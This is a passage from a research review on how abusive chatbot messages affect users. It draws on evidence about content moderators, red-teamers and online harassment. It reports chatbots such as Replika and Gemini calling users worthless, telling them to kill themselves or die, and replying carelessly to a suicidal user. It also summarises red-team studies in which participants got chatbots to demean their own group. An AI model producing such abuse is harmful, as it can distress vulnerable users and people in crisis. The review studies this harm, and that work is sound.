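| Category | Instances | Share of harmful instances | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | 1,678 | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| Physical aggression | 825 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
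| Verbal abuse | 658 | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 304 | 2.9% | 0.9% |

Even the last column covers only conversations people chose to share. The categories also include more than unprompted abuse. Verbal abuse includes hostile remarks about other people, and the self-harm category includes replies to users who raised the subject themselves. In one case, a user revealed a plan to die the next day and the chatbot gave the dangerous reply "just do your best".

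Other examples fit the definition well. Replika told users that they were worthless or weren't good at anything. It told one user "might as well kill yourself", and the user asked in shock whether it had really said that.

Zhang and colleagues describe four roles for the chatbot, depending on whether it or the user started the harmful behaviour and whether it took part directly or only encouraged it. A "perpetrator" starts the behaviour and carries it out, which is close to unprompted abuse. Counting the cases in each role would have been a good way to separate unprompted abuse from the rest, but they only give examples, so readers can't tell how many of the 658 instances of verbal abuse were unprompted.

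We can't assume that most of the abusive outputs were unprompted. In a popular challenge on the forum, users handed Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do. Chu and colleagues found no significant difference between the harassment scores of users and chatbots in the same conversations. Their collection of companion chats probably overlaps with this one.

Zhang and colleagues write that some users were disturbed when Replika claimed to have poisoned or shot itself. They don't give the number of cases, some of which happened in role-play. These scenes don't fit the definition of unprompted abuse well, because the chatbot doesn't insult the user or urge them to do anything, but they could still be upsetting in a way that an insult isn't. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people suffered great distress and loneliness after a breakup with an AI companion. Someone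 that attached might react to the companion's staged death much as they would to losing it, while a casual user might find the scene absurd, but the posts aren't enough to confirm either guess.

The users' emotions are hard to read even when they replied. When Replika called one user a failure, the user swore back at it, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of emotional distress. Another user asked what the chatbot had learned about them, was also called a failure, and thanked it with an expletive, which could have been an expression of hurt or a dry joke. Many posts contained no reaction, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this made the emotional impact hard to assess. They count a behaviour as harmful if it could plausibly cause harm, whether or not the user reported any.

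### A survey with a box for bullying

In a survey, Chandra and colleagues asked people with a history of mental health difficulties to recall a chatbot interaction that had affected them badly. Participants ticked the behaviours that best described the interaction and the effects it had on them. The listed behaviours included bullying or harassment, threats and offensive language, and the effects included anger or sadness, a feeling of dehumanisation, and lost trust in the chatbot.

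The published results don't show how many people ticked bullying or threats, or how badly those people were affected compared with everyone else. The duration and severity figures cover all 290 episodes together. The final list of 19 behaviours has no separate entry for bullying. The closest is "being disrespectful", which covers rude, aggressive, argumentative and dismissive language. The example given is a chatbot that took a condescending tone about a participant's religion, Mormonism.

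One participant called a chatbot's reply "borderline offensive" and said it made them feel unsupported and worse about themselves. They stopped using the chatbot for a while. Another asked about a mental health condition and got a judgmental answer that implied they were a "lost cause". Neither participant described a message like the one Gemini sent to Reddy.

Severe abuse was probably rare in the survey, because 70% of the episodes involved ChatGPT, mostly when people were looking for advice or information. Eight episodes involved Replika. One participant said the chatbot had talked like a human and tried to send blurred photos, which matches the app store reviews.

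Some of the worst effects followed replies that weren't abusive. One participant, who was looking for a job, reported a depressive episode and days of suicidal thoughts after asking a chatbot for help with a résumé and finding that it had left out key information. This suggests that the severity of someone's reaction is weak evidence of how abusive the message was, and that a bad reaction to an abusive message may depend heavily on how the person already felt. Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about context, using short stories about people who get the same harmful suggestion and react differently. The stories are fictional composites of survey answers, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it.

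In 83% of the episodes, participants said they felt the effect immediately. This helps to link the effect to the chatbot, since a reaction that starts within seconds of a message is hard to attribute to something that happened weeks later. It doesn't help much in establishing how long the effect lasted, which people may still misjudge in hindsight.

Some of the reported episodes may also be unreliable because of how participants were recruited. The main platform paid about $10 to those who qualified, which gave people a reason to report a bad experience. The team stopped recruiting on a second platform because of poor-quality answers.

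### Why a new detector ignores abuse

Developers can't survey every user, so some researchers look for warning signs in the chatbot's replies instead. In November 2026, Akpinar and colleagues presented a detector that checks for eight signs. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, a human past, a body or emotions. In the others, it encourages attachment to itself, presents itself as a substitute for human relationships, promises to always agree with the user, or helps the user invade someone's privacy. The detector doesn't check for insults, threats, sexual harassment or encouragement of self-harm.

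Akpinar and colleagues chose behaviours that could plausibly cause psychological harm, that they could define narrowly, and that a detector could recognise from a single reply. Abuse seems to meet all three criteria. "Please die", for example, is easier to recognise in one reply than a gradual attempt to make someone dependent. The researchers describe their list as incomplete and don't say why it omits abuse. Perhaps they thought existing moderation filters already caught it, although those filters can't distinguish unprompted abuse from abuse the user asked for.

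On replies that a person had labelled, the best version of the detector was right about 86% of the time when it flagged a behaviour, and it found about 76% of the cases. These are decent results for recognising behaviour, but Akpinar and colleagues stress that they don't measure harm, because nobody has yet compared the flags with how users fared. A detector of abuse would have the same limitation.

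In their tests on real Replika conversations, a language model acting as judge flagged 27% of replies for claiming a physical body. Most of the flagged replies contained stage directions between asterisks, the usual way to mark actions in role-play. If someone built a detector for threats, it would likewise mistake an imaginary slap in a scene the user had requested for a real threat.

They also used WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Their version had already been filtered for toxic content. That suits their purpose, but anyone who searches this version for unprompted abuse will miss whatever the filter removed.

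Their method for testing whether a behaviour tends to repeat would be worth applying to insults. In 705 conversations from people who had shown signs of delusion, they checked whether a behaviour became more likely right after it had appeared once. Behaviours common enough to measure were 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely at that point. Applied to insults, the method would show whether abuse comes in runs, as it seemed to when Yuanbao insulted Jianghan twice within two hours. This matters because getting five abusive replies is a different experience from getting one followed by a prompt apology.

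### Experiments with unfriendly machines

Recent experiments avoid the self-selection of reviews and shared chats, but their messages are much milder than the reported abuse.

*Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared several styles of chatbot feedback, including a blunt one called "Direct". Most people reacted badly to it, calling it rude or demanding, and some said they felt insulted, annoyed or startled. One felt as if the chatbot thought they were an idiot. Many didn't want to talk to it again. So a chatbot can upset people momentarily without saying anything abusive. But avoiding a rude chatbot is also a healthy response, and these comments don't show that the feeling lasted.

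In *Alleviating Interview Stress* (2026), 28 students in China did a mock job interview with a robot. The robot encouraged half of them and made remarks such as "Don't be ambiguous" to the other half. With 14 people in each group, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about 1.1 standard deviations, well above the usual threshold for a large effect. The experiment could therefore easily miss a moderate amount of distress. Interviewees also expect some pressure, unlike people asking an AI system for help with schoolwork.

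*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) randomly assigned some participants to a version of a film recommendation chatbot that used aggressive humour. The experiment tested a theory of chatbot personality, so it is of limited use for measuring distress.

The procedure in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) would suit the question better. Participants chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Afterwards, they saw the chatbot's answer again and rated how they had felt right after receiving it. The experiment tested manipulative replies, such as attempts to keep people from leaving, but researchers could use the same procedure to test a mild insult. The ratings would only cover how people felt in the first few minutes.

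No published study seems to have followed users for days or weeks after a hostile chatbot message. Longer studies have tested other factors. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, varied the conversation topic and the version of ChatGPT. Its spoken versions were either "delightful, spirited, and captivating" or "formal, composed, and efficient", and neither was hostile.

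*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) came closest to collecting the data needed to measure this harm. It assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games and followed them for 21 days. It surveyed their self-esteem and loneliness at the start, during the study and at the end, and some participants shared their chat logs. Researchers could search such logs for unprompted insults and advances, then check whether the same person's self-esteem dropped at the next survey. App reviews and Reddit posts don't allow this kind of before-and-after comparison. But if abusive replies are as rare as developers suggest, such a study would need a great many participants to record more than a handful.

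## What does disturbing material do to content moderators, and how much of that applies to users?

Content moderators review posts, images and videos that may break a platform's rules and decide whether to remove them. They see far worse material than most chatbot users will, and several research teams have measured their mental health. But moderators differ from users in how much disturbing material they see, who it is about and whether they expect it, so users won't necessarily have the same symptoms.

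*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) describes content moderation as repeatedly classifying potentially harmful material without being able to intervene in what it shows. The pace is often fast. Moderators on one platform had to review 900 videos a day, at 15 seconds each, and those on another handled 500 to 1,000 reports a shift. The material can include child sexual abuse, suicide notes and graphic death threats. On social media, moderators review hate speech most often.

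### A survey of 160 moderators

The best survey is Spence and DeMarco's *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025), which studied an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. The company employed about 200 moderators, and 160 of them (80%) answered, so the results can't come only from a few unhappy people who wanted to complain. The moderators were 30 years old on average, mostly male and mostly based in Asia, and had done the job for an average of 21 months.

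They filled in three scales. The CORE-10 measures psychological distress with ten questions about the past week, covering anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself. Scores run from 0 to 40, where 10 or less is non-clinical and 25 or more is severe. The Secondary and Vicarious Trauma Scale measures secondary trauma, meaning trauma-like symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering. It has 17 statements, including one that most people are not trustworthy, and scores run from 17 to 85. The third scale has seven questions about wellbeing over the past two weeks.

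On the CORE-10, 24.4% of the moderators had moderate to severe distress. (This figure is from the paper's results section; the abstract has "over a quarter".) Their average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a general-population sample that Spence and DeMarco cite. In a study of students, 17.2% scored in the moderate-to-severe range. Neither group was a matched comparison for young moderators in Asia, so some of the gap may reflect who takes these jobs and where they live.

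Spence and DeMarco wanted to check an earlier survey by their research group, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, which had recruited moderators anonymously through professional networks and social media.

| | Earlier survey | Spence and DeMarco |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the distress scale | 188 | 160 |
| Healthy range for distress | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
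| Score of 13 or more, a level linked to clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Distress was lower at the company, as one would expect if the earlier survey had attracted moderators whom the job had hurt. But the earlier group was also older, more often female and more often European, and had spent an average of over four years in the job. Company staff passed on the link to the later survey, so some moderators may have played down their symptoms even though their answers were anonymous. The true figure for moderators in general could be above or below both results. Neither survey measured anyone before they started the job.

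### Does more exposure go with more symptoms?

Spence and DeMarco compared moderators who saw distressing content daily, those who saw it weekly or monthly, and those who saw it less often. They found a dose-response relation, but nearly all of the difference was between the daily group and the other two. Moderators with daily exposure scored about 4.5 points higher on distress than the weekly or monthly group, and 4.7 points higher than those with rarer exposure. For secondary trauma, the gaps were 8.7 and 8.9 points. The two groups with less exposure differed by only about 0.2 points on each scale. Exposure was not significantly related to wellbeing.

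The gaps for daily exposure are sizeable, at about 0.6 standard deviations for distress and 0.7 for secondary trauma, based on the spread of scores in the whole sample. Their cause is less certain. Moderators reported how often they saw content that they found distressing, so the measure of exposure depends partly on their reaction. If two moderators had the same queue, one who was already depressed might find something upsetting every day, and the other only once a month. Counting the items each person reviewed would avoid this problem.

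The earlier survey also found more distress among moderators with daily exposure. That link stopped being statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult material, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. The researchers concluded that a supportive workplace protects moderators. Another possibility is that bad workplaces expose moderators to more disturbing material and also distress them in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that feeling bad about breaks may be a symptom of distress. If it is, adjusting for it would make exposure look less harmful than it is.

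Half of the 89 moderators who had previously worked in the company's customer support said their wellbeing had improved since moving to moderation, which is hard to explain by exposure alone. Spence and DeMarco suggest that a support service designed for moderators may explain the improvement. Dealing with customers all day may also be worse for some people than reviewing strangers' posts.

### Far fewer moderators have PTSD than score above the cut-off

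*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used both questionnaires and clinical interviews. In an international sample of 166 moderators, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD, as did five of 19 moderators in the United States. Trained interviewers assessed those 19 and diagnosed current PTSD in one.

The US study had a comparison group of 26 data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see distressing content. About 15% of them also scored above the questionnaire's cut-off, and none had PTSD at interview. The two groups didn't differ significantly on the questionnaire. This helps put the alarming percentages in surveys of moderators in context, since a fair number of people in ordinary technology jobs would also score above such cut-offs.

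Much of the very large difference in PTSD severity in the interviews (an effect size of 1.50) may come from the scoring rule. The interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had one, because their work material could count, and they averaged 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 80. Only one of the 26 comparison workers did. That person scored 1, and the group's average of 0.04 implies that the other 25 counted as zero. Some of those 25 may well have had trouble sleeping or concentrating, which would have added points if the interviewers had rated it.

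The evidence on depression avoids that problem. Interviewers diagnosed a current mood disorder in three moderators and no comparison workers. More than half of the moderators had experienced major depression at some point, compared with 27% of the comparison workers, but some of those episodes may have happened before the job. Three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly on depression.

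The number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing material did not reliably predict their symptoms, but most spent about four hours or less, so Gauthier and colleagues had little variation to measure. Frequent negative thoughts, such as "I'm a loser", were the most consistent predictor of both PTSD and depression symptoms, including three months later. Because such thoughts are close to being a symptom of depression themselves, the result is weak evidence about what started the depression. It suggests that an insult might hurt more when it repeats something the reader already believes, though nobody in this study read insults about themselves.

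### What the PTSD diagnosis says about screens

Exposure to traumatic details through a screen counts towards a PTSD diagnosis only if it is work-related. A moderator who watches videos of torture all day can therefore qualify, while someone who watches them at home and has the same nightmares can't qualify on this basis.

The rule determines which diagnosis a clinician can give, so it is not evidence that people are safe from such material outside work. Most abusive outputs, such as calling someone a waste of resources, would not qualify even if a moderator read them on shift, because they contain no details of anybody's death, injury or rape. The rule would matter for a user who asked for a recipe and received a graphic account of a real killing. If the AI system had made the killing up, it is unclear whether even a paid tester could qualify by reading about it, because the criterion refers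 to details of traumatic events and no event took place.

Even when exposure qualifies, most people do not develop PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4% of people exposed to a potentially traumatic event do. They add that learning fear by watching or hearing about others is generally less likely to cause lasting illness than facing physical danger oneself.

Moderation can still be followed by severe PTSD. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman in Barcelona with no psychiatric history who had moderated content for five years, including images of sexual assault and child abuse. For a year, she had experienced daily panic attacks, vivid nightmares and intrusive images of what she had seen. She avoided contact with her son and was intensely afraid for his safety. The disorder made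 it harder for her to work, and therapy and an antidepressant helped only partly. Her fears closely matched the material, which makes the job a convincing cause. However, one case can't show how often this happens, and the effects of viewing such images for five years are a poor guide to the effects of reading one paragraph of text.

### Following moderators over time

*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tracked 311 moderators in a resilience programme at TaskUs, a company that supplies moderation to other firms. TaskUs employed all the researchers and the moderators, ran the programme and paid for the moderators' time in it, so it had an interest in finding that they were doing well.

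Over the study's 18 months, average secondary traumatic stress hardly changed. On a scale from 10 to 50, it was 21.1 in the moderators' first three months, 21.5 some months later and 21.2 after about a year in the job. Burnout rose by 1.2 points on a similar scale, and satisfaction from helping others fell by 1.6. These changes were statistically significant but small.

The researchers credit the programme with keeping stress stable, but they did not study a comparison group without it, so stress might have stayed flat anyway. TaskUs also screens applicants for traits that it thinks will help them cope. The first survey came after an average of two months in the job, too late to measure any damage from the first weeks.

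Only 131 of the 311 took part in the third survey. Some had left or stopped answering, and others had joined too recently. The 180 without a third survey had an average starting secondary stress score of about 21.8, calculated from the published averages, compared with 20.2 for those who stayed in the study. This modest difference suggests that the less affected people may have remained. The results still make it unlikely that average symptoms climb steeply during the first year for moderators who are screened, supported and remain in the study.

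### One sitting with disturbing images

Few users have seen nearly as much disturbing material as moderators have, so experiments on ordinary people are a closer comparison for them. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports two such experiments. Participants judged whether 32 images broke a platform's rules. Only about 6% of participants had any experience of moderation. Most of the images were disturbing, showing subjects such as dead bodies, torture and cruelty to animals.

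The researchers tested whether blurring the images or removing their colour would help. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 309 people to view normal, blurred or greyscale images. In the second, 365 people chose a format. Neither change reduced anxiety, bad mood or the number of unwanted memories of the images. People who viewed blurred images said they had tried hard to imagine the missing details, which may be why blurring didn't help, but the experiments didn't test that explanation.

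Anxiety rose in every group. In the second experiment, it rose by more than four points on a 6-to-24 scale among people who had chosen modified images. Participants then read neutral science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind. They pressed it about nine times on average, but a few people with very high counts raised that average, and the instruction itself may have prompted some of the memories.

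So a single sitting can upset ordinary people and leave images in their heads for at least a few minutes. The researchers didn't measure how long this lasted. They warned everyone beforehand, so the experiments can't show what surprise would add. The harm they measured came from a couple of dozen disturbing pictures in a row.

In the second experiment, most people who had chosen greyscale said it made the images less upsetting, yet their anxiety and mood changed about as much as everyone else's. People can tell researchers how they feel but may be wrong about why, and the same may be true of what users write after a bad experience.

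### People who read what AI systems write

Data labelling and red-teaming resemble a chatbot user's situation more closely than content moderators' work does, because people in both jobs may spend hours reading machine-generated abusive text. Data labellers sort or tag material, some of which developers use to train AI systems. Red-teamers try to make an AI system produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the problem.

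There is little data on red-teamers or data labellers. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who worked with online content, only nine of whom did any red-teaming. Gauthier and colleagues included data labellers, but as a comparison group whose work wasn't supposed to be distressing, so the results don't show how reading abuse all day affects labellers.

Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, cite interviews and press accounts in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and poor sleep. They argue that part of the harm comes from the role. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, a red-teamer may have to think and write like a racist. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) similarly describes the job as requiring an "antagonistic imagination". A user who asks for help with homework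 and gets abuse back has played no such role, so this part of red-teamers' distress shouldn't carry over to users.

For Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), people reviewed transcripts of attempts to make a chatbot say something harmful. In a survey after ten tasks, they generally reported low levels of negative emotion and higher levels of positive emotion. But the survey was optional, and anyone who found the first few transcripts unbearable could have stopped before reaching it.

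The most informative study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), had only 20 participants. All were students or graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, a group many Koreans look down on. They spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to demean people like them, and most of their attempts succeeded. One participant had a chatbot play a job interviewer who belittled a candidate's education and regional accent.

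Distress and negative mood both rose, with effect sizes of about 1 each. These effect sizes are the average change divided by the spread of individual changes, so they show that most people got worse but not by how many points. Participants also became more conscious of prejudice against their group and thought others valued the group less. Their personal self-esteem didn't fall significantly, though a study of 20 people could easily miss a modest drop.

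Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their own future might not turn out well. The researchers offered support, and nobody reported sustained distress to them afterwards. Fourteen participants also said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop.

The study shows that people can feel hurt by text from a chatbot even when they asked for it and know exactly why it appeared. It doesn't show how much of the distress came from the text, because no comparison group did an equally difficult task with harmless material, and participants who found the task more frustrating also had larger increases in negative mood. The researchers also excluded seven applicants who showed signs of being on edge after past trauma. People like them can still use chatbots, and might be the most at risk from a surprise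 message.

### Text, images and getting used to it

Research on moderators rarely separates text from images. At the company that Spence and DeMarco surveyed, 77% of moderators saw hate speech and 34% saw child sexual abuse material, but the researchers did not compare the two groups' symptoms. Gonzalez and Matias cite work that links hate speech to intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness, so text alone may be enough to cause harm. But moderators who handle hate speech often see violent pictures as well, which could also explain these symptoms.

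Pendse and colleagues describe an experiment that separated the effects of text and images, though not with moderators. Slater and colleagues asked people to give electric shocks to a virtual character when she made mistakes in a memory test. The participants knew she wasn't real, but those who could see and hear her showed clear physical signs of stress. Those who communicated with her only by text also showed stress, but less. This is some reason to expect text to upset people less than images do, at least when someone else is suffering. Insults may be different, because text alone can fully convey them.

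Moderators also say that the material affects them less over time. If so, figures for experienced moderators would understate how distressing a first encounter is. In the earlier survey by Spence's group, people who had done the job for longer were no more distressed than newer ones. This could be because they had become desensitised, or because the worst affected had left. Numbness isn't always a good sign either, since emotional detachment can be a symptom of trauma.

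Kim and colleagues saw something closer to the opposite over 45 minutes. Some participants laughed at first because the chatbot was so blunt, but stopped finding it funny as the replies became more realistic and closer to their own lives. A user who gets one crude, generic insult might only laugh, but a message that draws on details from a long conversation would be more like the later replies.

### Which differences matter for a user

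The clearest reason to expect less harm to users is that they see far less disturbing material. A moderator may see more of it in a morning than a user would in years of conversations with chatbots. A user can also close the window, while a moderator with a quota has to open the next item. Some of the distress in these surveys is also unrelated to the content. Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators who thought poorly of their workplace culture were more depressed, a factor that doesn't apply to chatbot users.

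Users also see different material from moderators. Moderators' typical symptoms, such as fear for their children or distrust of strangers, are understandable reactions to seeing what people do to each other. A message that calls its reader worthless gives the reader no new reason to fear for their children. It might instead make them ashamed, which secondary trauma scales aren't designed to measure. Abuse addressed to the reader, which research on online harassment covers, could hurt more per message than abuse about a stranger, but studies of moderators can't measure this.

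Other differences should make the experience worse for users. Moderators know what the job involves and have usually agreed to it, whereas someone asking about a spreadsheet has no reason to expect a message wishing them dead. Moderators can also remove the item, which gives the experience some purpose, and they may have a colleague nearby who has seen the same thing. A user may be alone and unsure whether the message means anything.

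Who receives the message probably matters more than any of this. Employers choose moderators, and those who can't bear the work can leave. The studies sampled adults, and some researchers excluded people with signs of trauma. Chatbot users include children and people who opened the chatbot because they were in crisis, so the average moderator's reaction is a poor guide to how an abusive message would affect them.

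### What the exposure data imply for a single message

Gonzalez and Matias write that similar work harms people in other helping professions "even after small doses of exposure". Their examples include journalists who cover child cruelty and people who work with refugees. In those jobs, a small dose can mean many hours of exposure to other people's suffering, so this doesn't show that one message is enough to cause harm.

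Spence and DeMarco found a 4.5-point difference in distress for daily exposure to disturbing content. Even on the generous assumption that the content caused the entire difference, the effect of each item would be small. If the effect built up evenly over a month of about 20 working days, with one distressing item a day, each item would add about 0.2 points on a scale of 40, which nobody would notice. Daily exposure probably means several items a day over many months, so the effect of each one would be even smaller.

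The pattern of distress across exposure levels suggests an even lower figure. Moderators who saw distressing content weekly or monthly were no worse off than those who saw it less often, so symptoms may appear only above some threshold. But the data can't establish a threshold, because the margins of error on the reported differences in distress were nearly four points either way. A difference of a few points between the two groups with less exposure could have gone undetected.

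These results would usually miss short-lived distress, because the CORE-10 asks about the past week and most moderators who meet distressing content less than once a month would have seen none that week. Even if each item had distressed them for two days, their scores would usually be the same as if it had not affected them. Vidhay Reddy, who was scared for more than a day after Gemini told him to die, would probably have had an ordinary score two weeks later. The survey data are therefore evidence against lasting harm from a single exposure in most people, but they don't rule out a few days of distress.

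Averages can also hide a few severe reactions. An average rise of 0.2 points could mean that everyone gets very slightly worse, or that 49 people in 50 feel no different and one gets worse by 10 points, enough to move from the middle of the non-clinical range into moderate distress. The second possibility would be much more serious for a product with millions of users, but the two can't be distinguished using a survey of 160 moderators.

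## What does research on online harassment suggest about one hostile message?

Online harassment research covers directed abuse, meaning abuse addressed to the reader. Its subjects therefore resemble someone like Vidhay Reddy, whom Gemini told to die, more closely than content moderators do, since moderators mostly read abuse about strangers. But nearly all the harassers in this research are human, and many continue the abuse for months.

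### How common harassment is, and how much it upsets people

*The State of Online Harassment* (Vogels, 2021), a Pew Research Center report, describes a survey of 10,093 US adults about six behaviours. It classed name-calling and deliberate embarrassment as less severe, and physical threats, stalking, sexual harassment and sustained harassment as more severe. *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024), from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, covers only social media. It adds doxing (publishing someone's private information) and swatting (sending an emergency service to their home as a hoax). The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026) and Statistics Netherlands' *More victims of online crime in 2024* are more recent official surveys.

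| Survey | People asked | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogels | 10,093 US adults, 2020 | Any of six behaviours, ever | 41% |
| ADL | 2,479 US adults, 2024 | Any harassment, ever | 56% |
| ADL | The same adults | Severe harassment, past year | 22% |
| Australian Institute of Criminology | 10,593 online adults, 2025 | Any online abuse or harassment, past year | 24.9% |
| Statistics Netherlands | Over 33,000 people, 2024 | Threats, bullying, stalking or spreading of explicit images, past year | 4.1% |

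Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. The Australian figure includes people who were impersonated online, which can happen without any hostile words, while the Dutch survey used four fairly narrow categories. Seeing abuse is far more common than being targeted by it. In Ofcom's *Experiences of hateful content* (2026), 77% of UK adult internet users had come across hateful content in the past year, whoever it was aimed at.

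Vogels also reports how people felt about their most recent incident, which is more useful here than a lifetime total. Of people who had ever been harassed, 24% found the latest incident very or extremely upsetting. This share was 36% when the incident involved any of the more severe behaviours and 17% when it involved only name-calling or embarrassment. The share was also 17% among people who had faced just one type of behaviour, compared with about 40% among those who had faced several at once.

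As a starting guess, perhaps one person in six (17%) would find a plain insult very upsetting. People forget trivial insults, so the latest one they remember is probably nastier than most, which would make 17% too high. But three-quarters of these incidents happened on social media, where people half expect insults. Someone asking a chatbot to fix their code doesn't expect one, and the surprise could make it more upsetting.

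Women were more likely than men to find their latest incident very or extremely upsetting (34% vs. 14%). They were also more likely to have experienced sexual harassment and stalking, so part of this gap may come from differences in what happened to them rather than in how they react to the same message.

The wording of the question matters too. In Statistics Netherlands' *Nearly 2.5 million people victims of cybercrime in 2021* (2022), more than half of online bullying victims said they had problems because of it, compared with just over 10% of victims of hacking or purchase fraud. "Problems" is a lower threshold than being very upset, and bullying usually means more than one message. The Australian survey's harm figures don't help because the headline figure of 58.8% also covers victims of fraud and malware.

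### How strongly harassment goes with mental illness

The pooled evidence is mostly about children and teenagers. *Meta-analysis of the relationship between bullying and depressive symptoms* combined 31 cross-sectional studies of bullying in general and found an odds ratio of 2.77 for depression among bullied young people. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, and 1 means no difference. If 10% of children who aren't bullied are depressed, an odds ratio of 2.77 implies that about 24% of bullied children are.

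Children who only bullied others also had higher odds of depression (odds ratio 1.73), as did those who were both bullies and victims (3.19). Being bullied can't directly explain the higher odds in the first group, because those children weren't victims. Something else, such as a violent home, may make children more likely both to be depressed and to bully or be bullied. If so, it probably also explains part of the victims' odds ratio of 2.77.

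*Cyberbullying, mental health, and substance use experimentation among early adolescents* cites a meta-analysis of 57 studies, 40 of them cross-sectional, that found online bullying had a moderate effect on depression. *How to Stop Victims' Suffering?* cites a review of 37 studies that found a higher risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour among bullies, victims and children who were both. The higher risk among bullies again suggests that harm from the abuse isn't the whole explanation.

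Adults have received less attention. According to *Networks of Negativity*, a systematic review found that 42 of 43 studies reported harmful effects on adult victims of online harassment or stalking, including depression, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and panic attacks. This count doesn't measure the size of the effects, and it may overstate the agreement because studies that find nothing are harder to publish.

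*Digital harassment and its mental health impact among healthcare professionals* reviewed 24 studies of healthcare professionals, who often face abuse. Thirteen found depression and five found PTSD symptoms, particularly among people who had faced severe or prolonged harassment. These symptoms do not necessarily amount to diagnoses.

### How much of the distress came first

Longitudinal studies suggest that distress both follows victimisation and precedes it. *Exploring the Mediating Roles of State and Trait Anxiety* describes a meta-analysis by Marciano, Schultz and Camerini of 56 longitudinal studies of young people. Cyberbullying predicted later depression and anxiety, but depression and anxiety also predicted later cyberbullying. *How to Stop Victims' Suffering?* summarises an earlier meta-analysis of 18 longitudinal studies of peer victimisation, which found the same two-way pattern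 and called it a "vicious cycle".

Distress may come before the harassment for several reasons. An unhappy teenager may spend more time online, have fewer friends who would step in, or look like an easy target. Distressed users may also get more abuse from a chatbot, even though it doesn't look for easy targets, because they may use it more or mention their mental health. Copilot, for example, was more hostile when the emoji prompt mentioned PTSD.

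*Prospective associations between internet use and poor mental health* shows how much these earlier differences can matter. It followed a general-population sample and compared later anxiety in people with and without certain online experiences. The table gives odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals for the fully adjusted ones.

| Experience | No adjustment | Adjusted for social background and hours online | Also adjusted for earlier mental health problems |
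|---|---|---|---|
| Online bullying, females | 1.87 | 1.83 | 1.40 (0.81–2.40) |
| Online bullying, males | 3.35 | 3.02 | 2.59 (0.66–10.1) |
| Unwanted sexual comments, females | 1.51 | 1.46 | 1.18 (0.73–1.91) |
| Unwanted sexual comments, males | 2.53 | 2.37 | 2.26 (0.77–6.62) |

After the last adjustment, none of the links was statistically significant. For females, most of the drop in the estimates came from adjusting for earlier mental health, while adjusting for hours online made little difference. The estimates were still above 1, but the intervals were very wide, especially for males, so the data are compatible with no effect on anxiety or a fairly large one.

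Other studies do find an effect that remains after such adjustments. *Cyberbullying, mental health, and substance use experimentation among early adolescents* found that cyberbullying predicted more depressive symptoms a year later in a large and diverse US cohort. It also cites a study in China where the link persisted after five years. *Longitudinal Evidence on Peer Victimisation and Persistent Mental Health Outcomes in Youth* reviewed 17 studies of later depression, covering both online and offline bullying by peers. In the US and UK, bullying predicted depressive disorders in young adulthood even after researchers controlled for earlier psychiatric problems and family hardship.

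Being bullied probably causes some later depression, though less than an odds ratio of 2.77 would suggest. None of these studies isolates the effect of one message. Participants were asked whether they had been bullied, and few people would say yes because of one rude remark.

### One rejection or insult in the laboratory

Psychologists can't ethically harass volunteers for months, but they can reject or insult them once. In Cyberball, the standard rejection experiment, a participant plays an on-screen ball-tossing game with what they believe are other people, who stop passing them the ball after a few throws. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink et al., 2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants and found an average effect size above 1.4. If scores are normally distributed, the average rejected player would score lower than about 92% of the included players.

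That is a very large effect for such a minor event, partly because many of these studies ask about needs such as belonging and control. People who have just sat through a game without getting the ball will truthfully report that they didn't feel they belonged, even if they aren't very unhappy. An effect of 1.4 on such a scale therefore doesn't imply an equally large effect on the distress scales that researchers give to content moderators.

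It is less clear how long the feeling lasts. Hartgerink and colleagues found that the time since the rejection didn't predict the effect size at the last measurement, but most laboratory sessions are short, so this is weak evidence about the next day. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* covered a somewhat longer period. Rejected players were in a worse mood than included ones, and a debriefing designed to counteract the experience did not remove the difference. Several hours after leaving the laboratory, rejected players still described the experiment's impact on them more negatively than included players did.
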